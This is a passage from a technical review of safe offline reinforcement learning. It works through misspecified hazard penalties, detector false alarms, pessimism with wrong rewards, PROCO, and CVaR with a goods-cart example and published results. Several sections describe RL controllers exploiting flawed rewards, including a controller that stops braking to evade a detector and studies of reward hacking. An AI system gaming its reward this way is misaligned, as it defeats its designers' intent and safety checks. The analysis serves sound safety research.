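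Strictness can still be adjusted without a separate penalty, by changing $\delta$. When Gong and colleagues raised $\delta$ from 0.55 to 0.95, the cost fell from 1.94 to 0.09 times the limit on one task and from 2.21 to 0.72 times the limit on another. But $\delta$ does not directly set a limit on cost, which at $\delta = 0.85$ was well within the limit on the first task (0.17) and over it on the second (1.13). Each change to $\delta$ also requires retraining the policy.

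SafeMIL's cost has a similar weakness, because its loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding the same small amount to the cost of every step leaves the loss unchanged, so a limit of 10 on the learned total has no fixed meaning. Low and colleagues offer a setting that managers can understand, the minimum share $d$ of trips that should be acceptable. For $d=0.9$, they limit the average total of $-\log p_t$ to 0.105. If the network gives bad trips a 1% chance of being acceptable and all the others a 100% chance, this limit allows only about 2.3% bad trips, not the 10% that $d=0.9$ suggests. The setting is only as reliable as the network's probabilities, so the designers would need to check them on labelled trips kept out of training.

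## What happens when the reward or the penalty is wrong?

Misspecification is any difference between the reward or penalty used in training and what the designers want. A learned hazard penalty can have the wrong weight, so that the controller avoids a detected hazard too strongly or too weakly. The detector, the model that determines where the penalty applies, can miss a hazard. It can also respond to something that merely accompanies danger in the log, such as a driver's braking.

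### Wrong weights

The long route is best for the goods cart at any penalty above 200 per fall, so designers who choose 2,000 instead of 1,000 get the same controller. A penalty becomes too large only if the safer route also carries some risk. Suppose the cart falls on 0.01% of long trips and can stay parked for a reward of 0. The long route is then best for penalties from about 202 to 80,000, and staying parked is best above that.

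The designers can therefore be wrong about this weight by a large factor without doing harm, but a smaller error can do harm when each weight leads to a different speed.

### Missed falls and false alarms

If the detector registers only 40% of falls, the average penalty on a short trip drops from $0.01\lambda$ to $0.004\lambda$, and the weight $\lambda$ needed to make the long route better rises from 200 to 500. Designers who know the 40% figure can raise the weight to compensate.

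Now suppose the detector also raises a false alarm on 1% of long trips. The short route's score is $10-0.004\lambda$ and the long route's is $8-0.01\lambda$, so the short route scores higher at every penalty size. Its lead grows from 2 with no penalty to 5 at $\lambda=500$ and 8 at $\lambda=1{,}000$.

If $q_S$ and $q_L$ are the shares of short and long trips that the detector flags, the long route scores higher only when

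$$\lambda\,(q_S-q_L)>2$$

False alarms on 0.1% of long trips would raise the required penalty from 500 to about 670, and false alarms on 0.3% would raise it to 2,000. At 0.4% or more, no penalty works. Extra false alarms that are equally common on both routes do not change the required penalty.

Falls happen on no more than one trip in a hundred, even on the short route, so a detector that wrongly flags one safe trip in a hundred would raise at least about as many false alarms as there are falls. To find out whether a detector is good enough, people would also have to review many safe trips. Estimating a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points would take about 16,000.

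A cost limit doesn't solve the problem. If the limit is 0.2% and the detector misses 60% of falls, the cart can take the short route on half its trips and appear to meet the limit, although it falls on 0.5% of all trips. With the false alarms included, the measured cost is 0.4% if the cart always takes the short route and 1% if it always takes the long one. No policy meets the limit, so the Lagrange multiplier keeps growing and pushes the cart onto the short route every time.

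Missed falls are worse when they are concentrated in one place. Suppose a middle route earns 9, but soft ground there causes a fall on 2% of trips and the detector misses all of these falls. If the detector catches 40% of falls on the short route, any penalty above 250 moves the cart from the short route to the middle one, where it falls twice as often.

### Penalising the driver's response

A detector can also learn to recognise the human response to a hazard instead of the hazard itself. Suppose the cart drifts towards the drop on 5% of short trips, and the drivers always respond by braking hard, which prevents four out of five falls. In this log, hard braking identifies every dangerous moment. A detector that responds only to braking would look excellent, even on trips from the same log that the designers kept out of training.

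If the designers subtract $\lambda$ each time the detector responds, a controller that brakes like the drivers earns $10-0.05\lambda$ on the short route. One that never brakes earns 10 but falls on 5% of trips instead of 1%. Any positive penalty therefore favours the controller that never brakes. The detector's accuracy on the log doesn't prevent this, because that accuracy depended on the drivers braking when they were in danger, which the new controller doesn't do.

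Pessimism may prevent this failure. If every driver braked during every drift, the log contains no example of a drifting cart that coasted, so a pessimistic algorithm gives coasting a low value. That low value works against the bad penalty, which favors coasting.

### The survival instinct

Li and colleagues studied how much pessimism can make up for a wrong reward. They call a pessimistic algorithm's tendency to stay within the data support its survival instinct, and their theorem about it holds even when the reward is wrong. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward in the log, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the frequency of each state and action in the data. If the algorithm is pessimistic enough, it approximately solves

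$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb 1\bigl(\mu(s_t,a_t)=0\bigr)\right]\le 0$$

The constraint acts like a hazard cost of 1 for every step outside the data, although nobody has labelled any step as dangerous.

The proof uses the set of all reward functions that agree with $\tilde r$ on recorded steps but may be very low elsewhere. Under each of these, a pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover. One of these reward functions subtracts a large penalty for every unrecorded step. A policy that often left the data would score badly under it, so the policy the algorithm learns must rarely leave the data.

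Staying in the data helps only if policies that do so earn a high true return. Li and colleagues therefore add a second condition, positive data bias. For each wrong reward under consideration, they look at the policies that nearly maximise it while staying in the data. The data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased if even the worst of these policies comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible true return. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm then learns a policy that performs well with any of those rewards, provided that $\epsilon$ is small and the data cover everything an optimal policy would do.

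Recordings of an optimal policy have this bias because following that policy is the only way to stay in the data, but careless recordings can have it too. In a small grid world, Li and colleagues gave a true reward of +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. They stopped every recording that touched lava, let the others run to the end of the episode, and counted reaching the key as a success that lasts forever. As a result, longer recordings tended to be better, which they call length bias. The offline RL algorithm gave low values to recordings that ended early because it had no data on what came next. It found the key with zero rewards, random rewards and the true rewards negated, while a cloned controller failed.

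A supervisor who stops every cart trip that drifts too close to the drop creates the same bias, but only if the log doesn't record the stop as an ordinary end to the trip. If the log does record it that way, ending the trip becomes one more recorded behavior.

### About 16,000 controllers

The experiments compared five algorithms on simulated robots, using about 16,000 trained controllers, with the true reward and with the same kinds of wrong reward. Two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic, meaning that among value functions that fit the data, they favour ones under which the current policy scores poorly. The others were implicit Q-learning, conservative Q-learning and the decision transformer.

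The table shows some of the results on D4RL, a standard offline benchmark in which 100 is roughly an expert's score. "Medium" data come from one moderately good controller, "medium-replay" data from many controllers saved during training, and "medium-expert" data from both a moderately good controller and an expert one.

| Robot and data | Algorithm | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
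|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, medium | ATAC | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopping, medium-replay | ATAC | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walking, medium | ATAC | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walking, medium | Implicit Q-learning | 68.1 | 78.4 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| Walking, medium | Conservative Q-learning | 68.1 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Running, medium-expert | ATAC | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

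In the first row, all three wrong rewards did better than the true one. An episode ends when the hopping robot falls, so the robot travels farther in longer recordings, and a policy that keeps to situations found in the data also keeps the robot upright. With zero reward, the robot stayed up for almost all of the 1,000 steps, compared with an average of 457 in the data.

The medium-replay data contain many ways to stay upright, some of them slow, so keeping to behavior found in the data no longer determines how well the robot does. The running robot's recordings all last 1,000 steps, so they have no length bias, and ATAC did worse than cloning on them under every wrong reward. With wrong rewards, conservative Q-learning almost always failed on the walking robot, except on expert data. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms have the survival instinct, but they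 do not prove it for conservative or implicit Q-learning.

Two features of the set-up make the successes less surprising. First, Li and colleagues removed the steps in which the hopping and walking robots fell before training with wrong rewards, because otherwise the data would have included falling as a way to behave. This edit added information about danger to the data. On hopping data from a random controller, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 18.4 to 30.5 with the wrong ones. With the true reward and the falls removed, it scored 18.8, so much of the apparent advantage of the wrong rewards came from the edit. Second, Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism for each dataset and reward by measuring true performance in the simulator, which designers with only a log can't do.

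Removing the cart's falls from the log would work if each fall developed over several steps, because the states just before the fall would have no recorded continuation and a pessimistic algorithm would avoid them. But if the ground gives way without warning on 1% of ordinary short trips, removing the falls makes the short route look perfectly safe in the log.

On 15 tasks with a simulated robot arm, results with wrong rewards were generally at least as good as with cloning. When the arm had to insert a peg, cloning succeeded 58% of the time, ATAC with the true reward 82%, and ATAC with wrong rewards 83% to 92%. But when it had to open a drawer, cloning succeeded 88% of the time, ATAC with the true reward 72%, and ATAC with wrong rewards 35% to 69%.

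Li and colleagues also tested safety directly by deleting every step with a cost from 16 Safety Gymnasium datasets and training ATAC and PSPI on the rest, without any penalty. ATAC met the cost limit on nine tasks and PSPI on six. The best specialised safe method for each task, which had the full data and the cost labels, met it on seven. But on the four tasks in which a robot circles within a boundary, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. Deleting unsafe steps can therefore achieve much of what a penalty does, but it requires correct labels for those steps.

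### Later evidence and better benchmarks

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) independently found similar results in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. When they replaced the rewards in D4RL with zeros or with the dataset's average reward, many algorithms still performed surprisingly well. Performance fell significantly in mazes where the controller had to reach randomly chosen goals, because the recordings contained routes to many places and only the reward identified the right one.

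Researchers who learn rewards from human comparisons have since moved to harder data. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced new robot-arm datasets because high scores on D4RL did not show that a learned reward was right. On a box-closing task, implicit Q-learning succeeded 93% of the time with the true reward and 10% with a standard reward model trained on 500 comparisons. On a drawer-opening task, the figures were 100% and 98%, so a poor reward can still go undetected on some of the new tasks.

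*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses these datasets because algorithms cannot learn the tasks from random or constant rewards. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes D4RL as less suitable for testing learned rewards.

These datasets come from the same robot-arm simulator in which Li and colleagues had success with wrong rewards. The results likely differ because the newer recordings are more varied and because Li and colleagues modified the simulator to end an episode when the arm succeeded. They note that without this change every recording would last 500 steps and the data would generally have no positive bias. Whether a wrong reward does harm can therefore depend on how episodes end in the logged data.

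### Wrong rewards as a control

Li and colleagues propose that researchers train every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. If the results are equally good, the experiment has not shown that the algorithm makes use of the reward. They also turn the results into a measure of data bias:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}}$$

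$\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained on each wrong reward. With $\hat J^*=100$, the ATAC scores in the table give a bias of about 12 for the hopping robot's medium data and 1.9 for its medium-replay data. For the running robot, the bias is 1.7. The measure depends on the algorithm. It also requires true returns, so it is easier to use in a simulator than on a working machine.

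The same control experiment would work for a learned hazard penalty. Researchers could train one controller with the penalty, one without it, and one with the penalty values shuffled among the recorded steps. Shuffling preserves the average size of the penalty but removes information about where the danger is. If all three controllers have the same accident rate, any safety benefit comes from staying near the data, not from the hazard detector.

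Some earlier experiments include part of this comparison. The penalty clearly mattered in Chemingui and colleagues' drone task, but in Wang and Zhang's experiments most of the performance came from choosing good trajectories to copy.

### More data can make a bad penalty worse

Suppose every driver in the log took the long route, and the detector catches 40% of falls and raises false alarms on 1% of long trips. With a penalty of 500, the long route scores 3 on average and the short route would score 8. Because the short route isn't in the log, a pessimistic algorithm keeps the cart on the long route, and the bad detector does no harm. If the designers then add several thousand short trips to the log, the algorithm can estimate the value of both routes, and the cart switches to the short route, which has the drop.

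Designers with a correct penalty could train a better controller on more varied data. But more varied data also widen the range of controllers that training with a wrong penalty could produce. Li and colleagues make this point about rewards and suggest that diverse data may even hurt without a good reward.

Data can also be biased in the wrong direction. If all the logged trips use the short route, a pessimistic algorithm might give the long route a value of −50, although its true value is 8. The correct penalty of 200 or a little more would then not change the cart's choice, because the short route still scores about 8. The cart would leave the short route only if the penalty were above 6,000. Li and colleagues warn that when the bias in the data conflicts with what the designers want, even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour.

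### Discounting uncertain labels

Ordinary pessimism gives little protection against wrong labels in well-covered data, because its penalty is proportional to the uncertainty of each estimate, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In the grid world above, that penalty shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of times the step appears in the log, so a step that appears 10,000 times gets almost no uncertainty penalty, even if its hazard label is wrong every time.

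A different approach is to estimate how reliable the labels are. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several value functions and also measures how much human raters disagree. The controller then ranks actions by

$$\frac{m(s,a)}{1+k\,(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

where $m$ is the average value estimate, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among the value functions, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among the raters, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts.

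In a simulated grid with three traps that wrongly gave a reward, this controller entered traps 274 times in its last 100 episodes, 94% less often than a standard controller, which entered them about 4,290 times. Conservative Q-learning did no better than the standard controller, with about 4,370 entries. But the new controller's average reward was only 1.23, while reaching the goal gave 10, so it may also have seldom reached the goal. The controllers learned by trial and error, and the raters were simulated.

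The formula is also unsuitable for a large hazard penalty, because it brings negative values closer to zero. Suppose an action has an estimated value of −10, and the uncertainty makes the denominator 5. Its score becomes −2, so it ranks above a well-understood action with a value of −5. Singha's guarantees avoid this problem only by assuming that the values are positive.

For a separate cost, designers should raise the estimate instead. If five detectors put the rate of falls on the short route at 0.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, adding two standard deviations gives 1%, which happens to be the true rate, so the required penalty returns to 200. But if all five learned from the same log and miss the same falls, or if all five respond to braking, their estimates agree and the correction is zero. Singha's method depends on uncertainty being higher where the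 reward is wrong.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that giving unlabelled steps a reward of zero often works well, without any learned reward model. Zero is the most cautious choice when rewards are never negative, because no step can have a lower reward. Giving unlabelled steps a cost of zero is the least cautious choice, because it marks them all as safe.

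### Asking people where the models disagree

Designers can also use disagreement between detectors to choose which recordings to show to people. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) choose the comparison whose answer is expected to reveal most about the reward model. For the cart, suppose one detector gives a trip a 90% chance of being unsafe and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about a reviewer's answer, but under either detector alone the uncertainty is only 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is how much the answer is expected to reveal about which detector is right. If both detectors gave 50%, the difference would be zero, and the trip might simply be ambiguous.

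Training several large networks for this purpose is slow. Zhou and Biyik instead track uncertainty in a small set of numbers that control the whole network. Across their tests, the method's uncertainty estimates were at least as well calibrated as those of four alternatives, and it ran much faster. But if every plausible version of the model misses a hazard, the method still can't use that hazard to select a trip for review.

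The human answers may be wrong too. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* uses people's comparisons to place recordings in a ranked list, so each answer also helps to order other pairs. In a simulated lever-pulling task, even with 30% of the answers reversed, this method did better than the same kind of reward model trained on separate, correct comparisons.

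### Planning for the worst plausible reward

When feedback leaves several rewards possible, designers can choose a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define the robust choice as the one with the smallest worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\bigl[J_r(\pi_r^*)-J_r(\pi)\bigr]$$

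$\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards that fit the feedback, and $\pi_r^*$ is the best policy under reward $r$.

Suppose the drivers' behaviour is consistent with any penalty from 100 to 1,000 per fall. The long route is worth 8 under either extreme. The short route is worth 0 under the largest penalty, so always taking it could lose 8 compared with the better route. It is worth 9 under the smallest, so always taking the long route could lose 1. Taking the short route on one trip in nine gives the smallest worst-case loss, an average of 0.89 per trip.

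Designers can use this remaining loss to judge whether the feedback is good enough. If a loss of 0.89 is too much, they need more evidence about the penalty. But the robust mixture still sends the cart past the drop on 11% of trips, so a cautious site might prefer a loss of 1. The method also works only if the set contains the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm covers the narrower task of judging how much better one policy is than another, and they tested it only in a small illustrative experiment.

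### Staying close to the behaviour policy

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) combine worst-case planning with closeness to a reference policy, which could be the behaviour policy in the offline setting. They assume that the training reward, called the proxy, has a known correlation $\rho$ with the true reward on the steps the reference policy takes. On other steps, the two rewards may differ in any way.

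Let $\hat r$ be the proxy, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. In units of the true reward's standard deviation, a new policy's improvement over the reference is at least

$$\rho\,\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]^2}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits differ from the reference policy's. The method maximises this lower bound. When the correlation is low, the second term matters more and the policy has to stay closer to the reference. The bound doesn't apply to a policy that takes steps the reference never takes, because the proxy could be arbitrarily wrong there.

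This would help with the braking detector. If the drivers always braked when the cart drifted, the guarantee doesn't cover a controller that coasts, however good its proxy reward looks.

Suppose a log is split equally among the cart's short route, its long route and the slow detour that earns 2. The designers leave out the hazard penalty, although the true penalty for a fall is 400. The task reward then has a correlation of 0.84 with the true reward. Maximising the task reward sends the cart along the short route every time, for a true average of 6. The robust objective gives a mixture of 57% short trips and 43% long ones, with a true average of 6.9, compared with 5.3 in the log. If the true penalty for a fall is 1,000, the same mixture averages 3.4, just above the log's 3.3, while the short route averages 0.

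However, the guarantee is only relative to the log, so if the drivers were reckless, a controller can improve on them and still be dangerous. In both cases, always taking the long route would earn 8, but nothing in the task reward favors that choice.

Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case returns in five simulated environments than an earlier method that penalises distance from the reference policy but relies on a single proxy. They stress that their method needs accurate estimates of how often each policy visits each state and action. Such estimates are hard to obtain from a fixed log, as COptiDICE's benchmark results suggest. Designers would also need some true hazard labels to determine $\rho$.

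## What happens when hazards are rare or missing from the recordings?

A log with no accidents is weak evidence that a route is safe. If the goods cart falls on 1% of its short trips, the chance that a log of 300 short trips contains no falls is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. If it falls on 0.1% of them, the chance is about 74%.

It does give an upper bound. With a true fall rate of $p$, the chance of $n$ trips without a fall is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate for which this chance is still 5% satisfies

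$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n$$

After 300 trips without a fall, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a fall per trip is about 1%. This bound holds only if the trips are independent and future trips take place under the same conditions, so a log from a dry summer gives no bound for icy ground.

### Training and testing with few falls

Suppose the designers set a penalty of 400 per fall, twice what the cart needs, and an algorithm estimates the fall rate from 300 short trips. One recorded fall adds an average penalty of 1.33 per trip, less than the extra 2 that the short route earns. The cart therefore chooses the long route only if the log contains at least two falls. If the true fall rate is 1%, the log contains fewer than two about 20% of the time. If it contains none, raising the penalty does not change the cart's choice.

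The designers could use the upper bound instead of the estimate. The short route would then get a fall rate of 1% and an average score of 6, below the long route's 8. But if the log also contains 300 trips on the long route without a fall, that route also gets a fall rate of 1% and its score drops to 4, so the cart still takes the short route. When neither route has a recorded fall, the bound depends only on how often people used each route.

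To show with 95% confidence that a finished controller keeps the cart within the managers' limit of 0.2%, the site needs 1,500 trips without a fall. A controller that falls on 0.1% of trips, half the permitted rate, would pass this test only 22% of the time. A test that allows one fall needs about 2,370 trips for the same confidence.

### Estimating a new controller's accident rate from old trips

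The bound above applies to whoever drove the logged trips. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy $\pi$ would perform from data that another policy produced. One standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the trips that the new policy would have been more likely to make:

$$\hat C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,c_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy, and $c_i$ is 1 if trip $i$ ended in a fall and 0 otherwise.

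Suppose drivers took the short route on 10% of 3,000 trips, and the new controller always takes it. Each short trip gets a weight of 10 and each long trip a weight of 0, so the log gives no more information than 300 trips by the new controller. Three recorded falls on short trips give an estimated fall rate of 1%, and adding or removing one fall changes that estimate by a third of a percentage point. If the log contains no falls, the estimate is zero, however large the weights are.

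Most controllers differ from the drivers at many steps, and the weights multiply across steps. If the drivers had a 90% chance of choosing the controller's action at each of 100 steps, only about one logged trip in 38,000 would match the controller throughout. Collecting 300 matching trips would require logging more than 11 million trips.

A cost critic avoids this problem by learning from single steps, so it can combine the start of one trip with the end of another. But its estimates would need to be accurate to within about 0.001 to tell a fall rate of 0.1% from 0.2%. If the log has no falls, the critic learns a cost of zero wherever it has data and extrapolates everywhere else.

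With a simulator, designers can make dangerous conditions more common and then reweight the results to correct for the change. This requires knowing which way to shift the conditions, which may be unclear in a complex system (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024, *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*).

### Recordings that stop before the accident

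Recording more trips would eventually capture some falls if they were missing only by chance, but not if people stop every episode before the harm occurs. Statisticians call these interrupted recordings censored because they end before the outcome of interest.

Suppose the site attaches a safety cable to the cart during data collection and ends each recording when the cable goes tight. One recording ends with the cart 1.5 m from the edge and moving at 2 m/s. Every step has a hazard label of 0, although the cart would have fallen without the cable. If the cable went tight on 20 of 1,000 trips, the log does not show on how many of those 20 the driver could have stopped the cart in time without it. Counting all 20 as falls gives a cautious fall rate of 2%, while counting only recorded falls gives zero.

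A hazard critic learns nothing useful from a log that contains no hazards. If every recorded state has $h=-1$, the critic's target is also −1 everywhere, so it classifies every state as feasible. FISOR maximizes reward in the states that the critic classifies as feasible, so it then maximizes reward everywhere.

### PROCO: adding the hazard from a written rule

In May 2026, *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* introduced PROCO, a method for logs with few or no violations. PROCO takes the missing information from a plain-language description of the hazard.

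1. A language model reads the description and writes a short program that labels each state as safe or unsafe. The instructions ask it to be cautious and to label near-violations as unsafe too.
2. The algorithm checks the program on the log. The program must flag between 10% and 30% of the safe samples, as well as all of a small set of known unsafe ones. If it fails, the language model gets the results and tries again, up to ten times.
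3. Several networks learn from the log to predict the next state.
4. Starting from recorded states, the algorithm adds random noise to the current policy's actions and predicts where they lead. It keeps only the predictions that the program labels as unsafe.
5. The hazard critic learns from the relabelled log and these generated examples. The reward critic and the policy learn only from the original recordings.

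In one test, a robot pushed a box among hazards and pillars. In the description, the robot was unsafe within 0.3 m of a hazard or in contact with a pillar. The first program used distances of 0.3 m for hazards and 0.45 m for pillars, and flagged only 2% of the safe samples. The second used 0.6 m and 0.75 m and flagged 40%. The third used 0.45 m and 0.6 m and passed.

For generated examples, the hazard critic's target uses the most dangerous next state that any of the networks predicts.

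The cautious labels are necessary because the networks become less accurate the further ahead they predict. In the main experiments they predict only one step, or a tenth of a second. A cart 1.5 m from the edge and moving towards it at 2 m/s would take seven or eight steps to reach it, so the networks would not predict a fall. If the program labels everything within 1.4 m of the edge as unsafe, the cart enters the unsafe zone in one step, and the networks can predict that. But like any fixed safety distance, this also labels a slow cart as unsafe when it could easily stop.

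### How much safety PROCO added, and at what cost

Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data from 17 Safety Gymnasium datasets and kept 100 unsafe samples per task to check the programs. They combined PROCO separately with FISOR, LSPC-O, and CAPS, which proposes several actions and chooses one that meets the cost limit. The table gives averages over the 17 tasks. A cost of 1 in the table corresponds to a total cost of 10 per episode, the highest that counts as safe.

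| Method | Alone: safe tasks, reward, cost | With PROCO: safe tasks, reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0, 0.50, 10.70 | 15, 0.14, 0.60 |
| CAPS | 1, 0.38, 4.96 | 12, 0.11, 0.69 |
| LSPC-O | 2, 0.38, 6.99 | 8, 0.19, 1.44 |
| Cloning | 0, 0.36, 4.44 | Not tested |

FISOR alone was less safe than copying the safe data, although it had been the safest method in several earlier comparisons. Even when Xue and colleagues put back 10% of the benchmark's unsafe data, FISOR's average cost was about 7 alone, compared with about 0.75 with PROCO.

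PROCO severely reduced FISOR's reward, which was below 0.1 on nine of the 17 tasks, so on many of them the robot was safe largely because it did very little. The programs are designed to flag at least a tenth of the safe data, which probably explains part of the loss.

Most of the improvement in safety came from the written rule. When Xue and colleagues relabelled the log with the program but left out the generated examples, the average cost was 1.27, compared with 10.70 for FISOR. Adding the generated examples lowered the cost to 0.60 and raised the number of safe tasks from seven to 15. Longer predictions raised the average cost, which reached 4.41 at five steps ahead. The increase came from the navigation tasks, where the robot's surroundings are hard to predict.

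Without the checks, the average cost was 1.45 and only eight tasks were safe. A site with no recorded violations could still check how many safe samples a program flags, but it would not have the 100 unsafe samples, which can reveal errors that are hard to see from the description. In a task with a speed limit, a program with a 5% safety margin missed 2% of the unsafe samples because speed was recorded at the end of each step and the robot could exceed the limit mid-step. The language model had to widen the margin to 15%.

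Xue and colleagues also present a theorem that PROCO cannot make a method less safe by lowering its hazard estimates. The proof treats an expectile as a quantile. Replacing one positive value in a set with a smaller positive value can turn a positive expectile negative, which cannot happen with a quantile. In the earlier example with values of 25 and −1, the expectile was 1.6. If the 25 becomes 5, the expectile falls to −0.4, and the state changes from infeasible to feasible. This flaw in the proof doesn't affect logs without any violations, because every original estimate there is negative and PROCO can only raise it.

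The method needs a rule that a program can compute from the recorded state. For the cart, the log would have to include the distance to the edge, and Xue and colleagues say that PROCO doesn't yet work with camera images. They add that a human expert could write the program instead. PROCO therefore depends on somebody already knowing about the hazard, and it would not discover the drop.

Each score is an average over only 60 episodes, 20 for each of three trained controllers. Even if a task had no violations in those episodes, the upper bound on the true share of episodes with a violation would be about 5%.

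### Why pessimism looked safer in 2023

These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose algorithms ATAC and PSPI often met a cost limit after training on filtered data. Their theory also suggests that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm should avoid going past the point where the cable went tight.

Much of the conflict comes from the different cost limits. Li and colleagues allowed a total cost of 34.29 per episode, more than three times the limit in the PROCO experiments. The two sets of experiments share 12 tasks, in which a simulated point robot or car presses buttons, reaches goals or pushes a box. The next table shows the published results for these tasks, converted to total cost per episode.

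| Trained on safe data only | Average reward | Average total cost | Tasks within 34.29 | Tasks within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 0.22 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| PSPI | 0.21 | 37 | 6 | 0 |
| Cloning | 0.22 | 42 | 5 | 0 |
| FISOR | 0.52 | 118 | 1 | 0 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.09 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

By the stricter standard, ATAC and PSPI were not safe on any of these tasks. Their average reward and cost were close to those of cloning, so most of their safety may have come from the filtered data. This comparison slightly disadvantages them, because Li and colleagues picked the degree of pessimism for each task that gave the highest reward within the looser limit. That choice favours controllers that use up most of the permitted cost. With a different choice, ATAC and PSPI might have met a limit of 10 on some tasks.

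The limit does not explain why FISOR's cost was three times ATAC's. FISOR builds on implicit Q-learning, and Li and colleagues did not prove that implicit Q-learning has the survival instinct. FISOR also optimized for reward much more aggressively. The tuning differed too, since Xue and colleagues used mostly default settings.

The PROCO comparison also leaves out the four circle tasks, where ATAC did worst, and includes five speed-limit tasks instead.

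Results from filtered data may also not carry over to censored data, in which a supervisor stopped the recording. Li and colleagues deleted individual steps with a cost from finished recordings. Robots in these tasks can drive through a hazard and carry on, so a filtered recording can resume on the far side of the hazard, while a censored one ends where the supervisor stopped it.

To settle whether pessimism is enough without hazard labels, researchers could train ATAC and FISOR on the same data, each with and without PROCO's labels, and compare them at several cost limits. They would have to choose all settings without measuring safety in the simulator. They would also need two versions of each dataset, one with the unsafe steps deleted and one in which every recording ends shortly before its first violation. If ATAC met the strict limit on the second version without any labels, pessimism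 would be enough for recordings cut off this way. A simpler test would be to delete every step that PROCO's program flags and train ATAC on the rest.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Some researchers deal with rare accidents by changing what the controller maximises. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes instead of all of them:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

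Here $Z$ is the return, and $F_Z^{-1}(\tau)$ is the value that the return stays below with probability $\tau$.

Suppose the penalty for a fall is 100, which was too small to change the route when the cart maximised the ordinary average. A short trip earns 10 without a fall and −90 with one. The worst 10% of short trips consist of the 1% that end in a fall and another 9% that earn 10, for an average of 0. The long route always earns 8, so a cart that maximises CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$ takes the long route. With CVaR, any penalty above 20 is enough to make the cart take the long route, whereas the ordinary average requires a penalty above 200. In this example, the designers could get the same result by keeping the ordinary average and multiplying the penalty by ten.

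The objective still depends on examples of bad outcomes. If the log contains 300 short trips and no falls, the worst 10% of those trips also earn 10, and the cart takes the short route.

*Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) introduced O-RAAC, an early method for learning a CVaR policy from a fixed log. Its critic learns the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. An autoencoder imitates the recorded actions, and the policy stays near the data by making small changes to the imitated actions to raise the CVaR.

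Armengol Urpí and colleagues illustrated the objective with a simulated car that risks large penalties when it drives too fast, using a version of the method without the imitation part. The car stayed below the risky speeds and earned 48.0, both on average and in the worst 10% of cases. A standard algorithm earned 79.8 on average but only 15.6 in the worst 10%. They also report that the full offline method had better worst-case performance than risk-neutral methods on simulated robots.

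### Extrapolating from near misses

The smaller $\alpha$ is, the fewer recordings determine the result. With $\alpha=0.001$, a log of 5,000 trips provides only five. Extreme value theory uses less extreme outcomes to estimate the more extreme ones. For many distributions, if $X$ is a loss and $u$ is a high threshold, the amount by which losses exceed $u$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

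$$P(X-u>y\mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ measures how far losses typically exceed the threshold, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly the tail decays. When $\xi=0$, the right side becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

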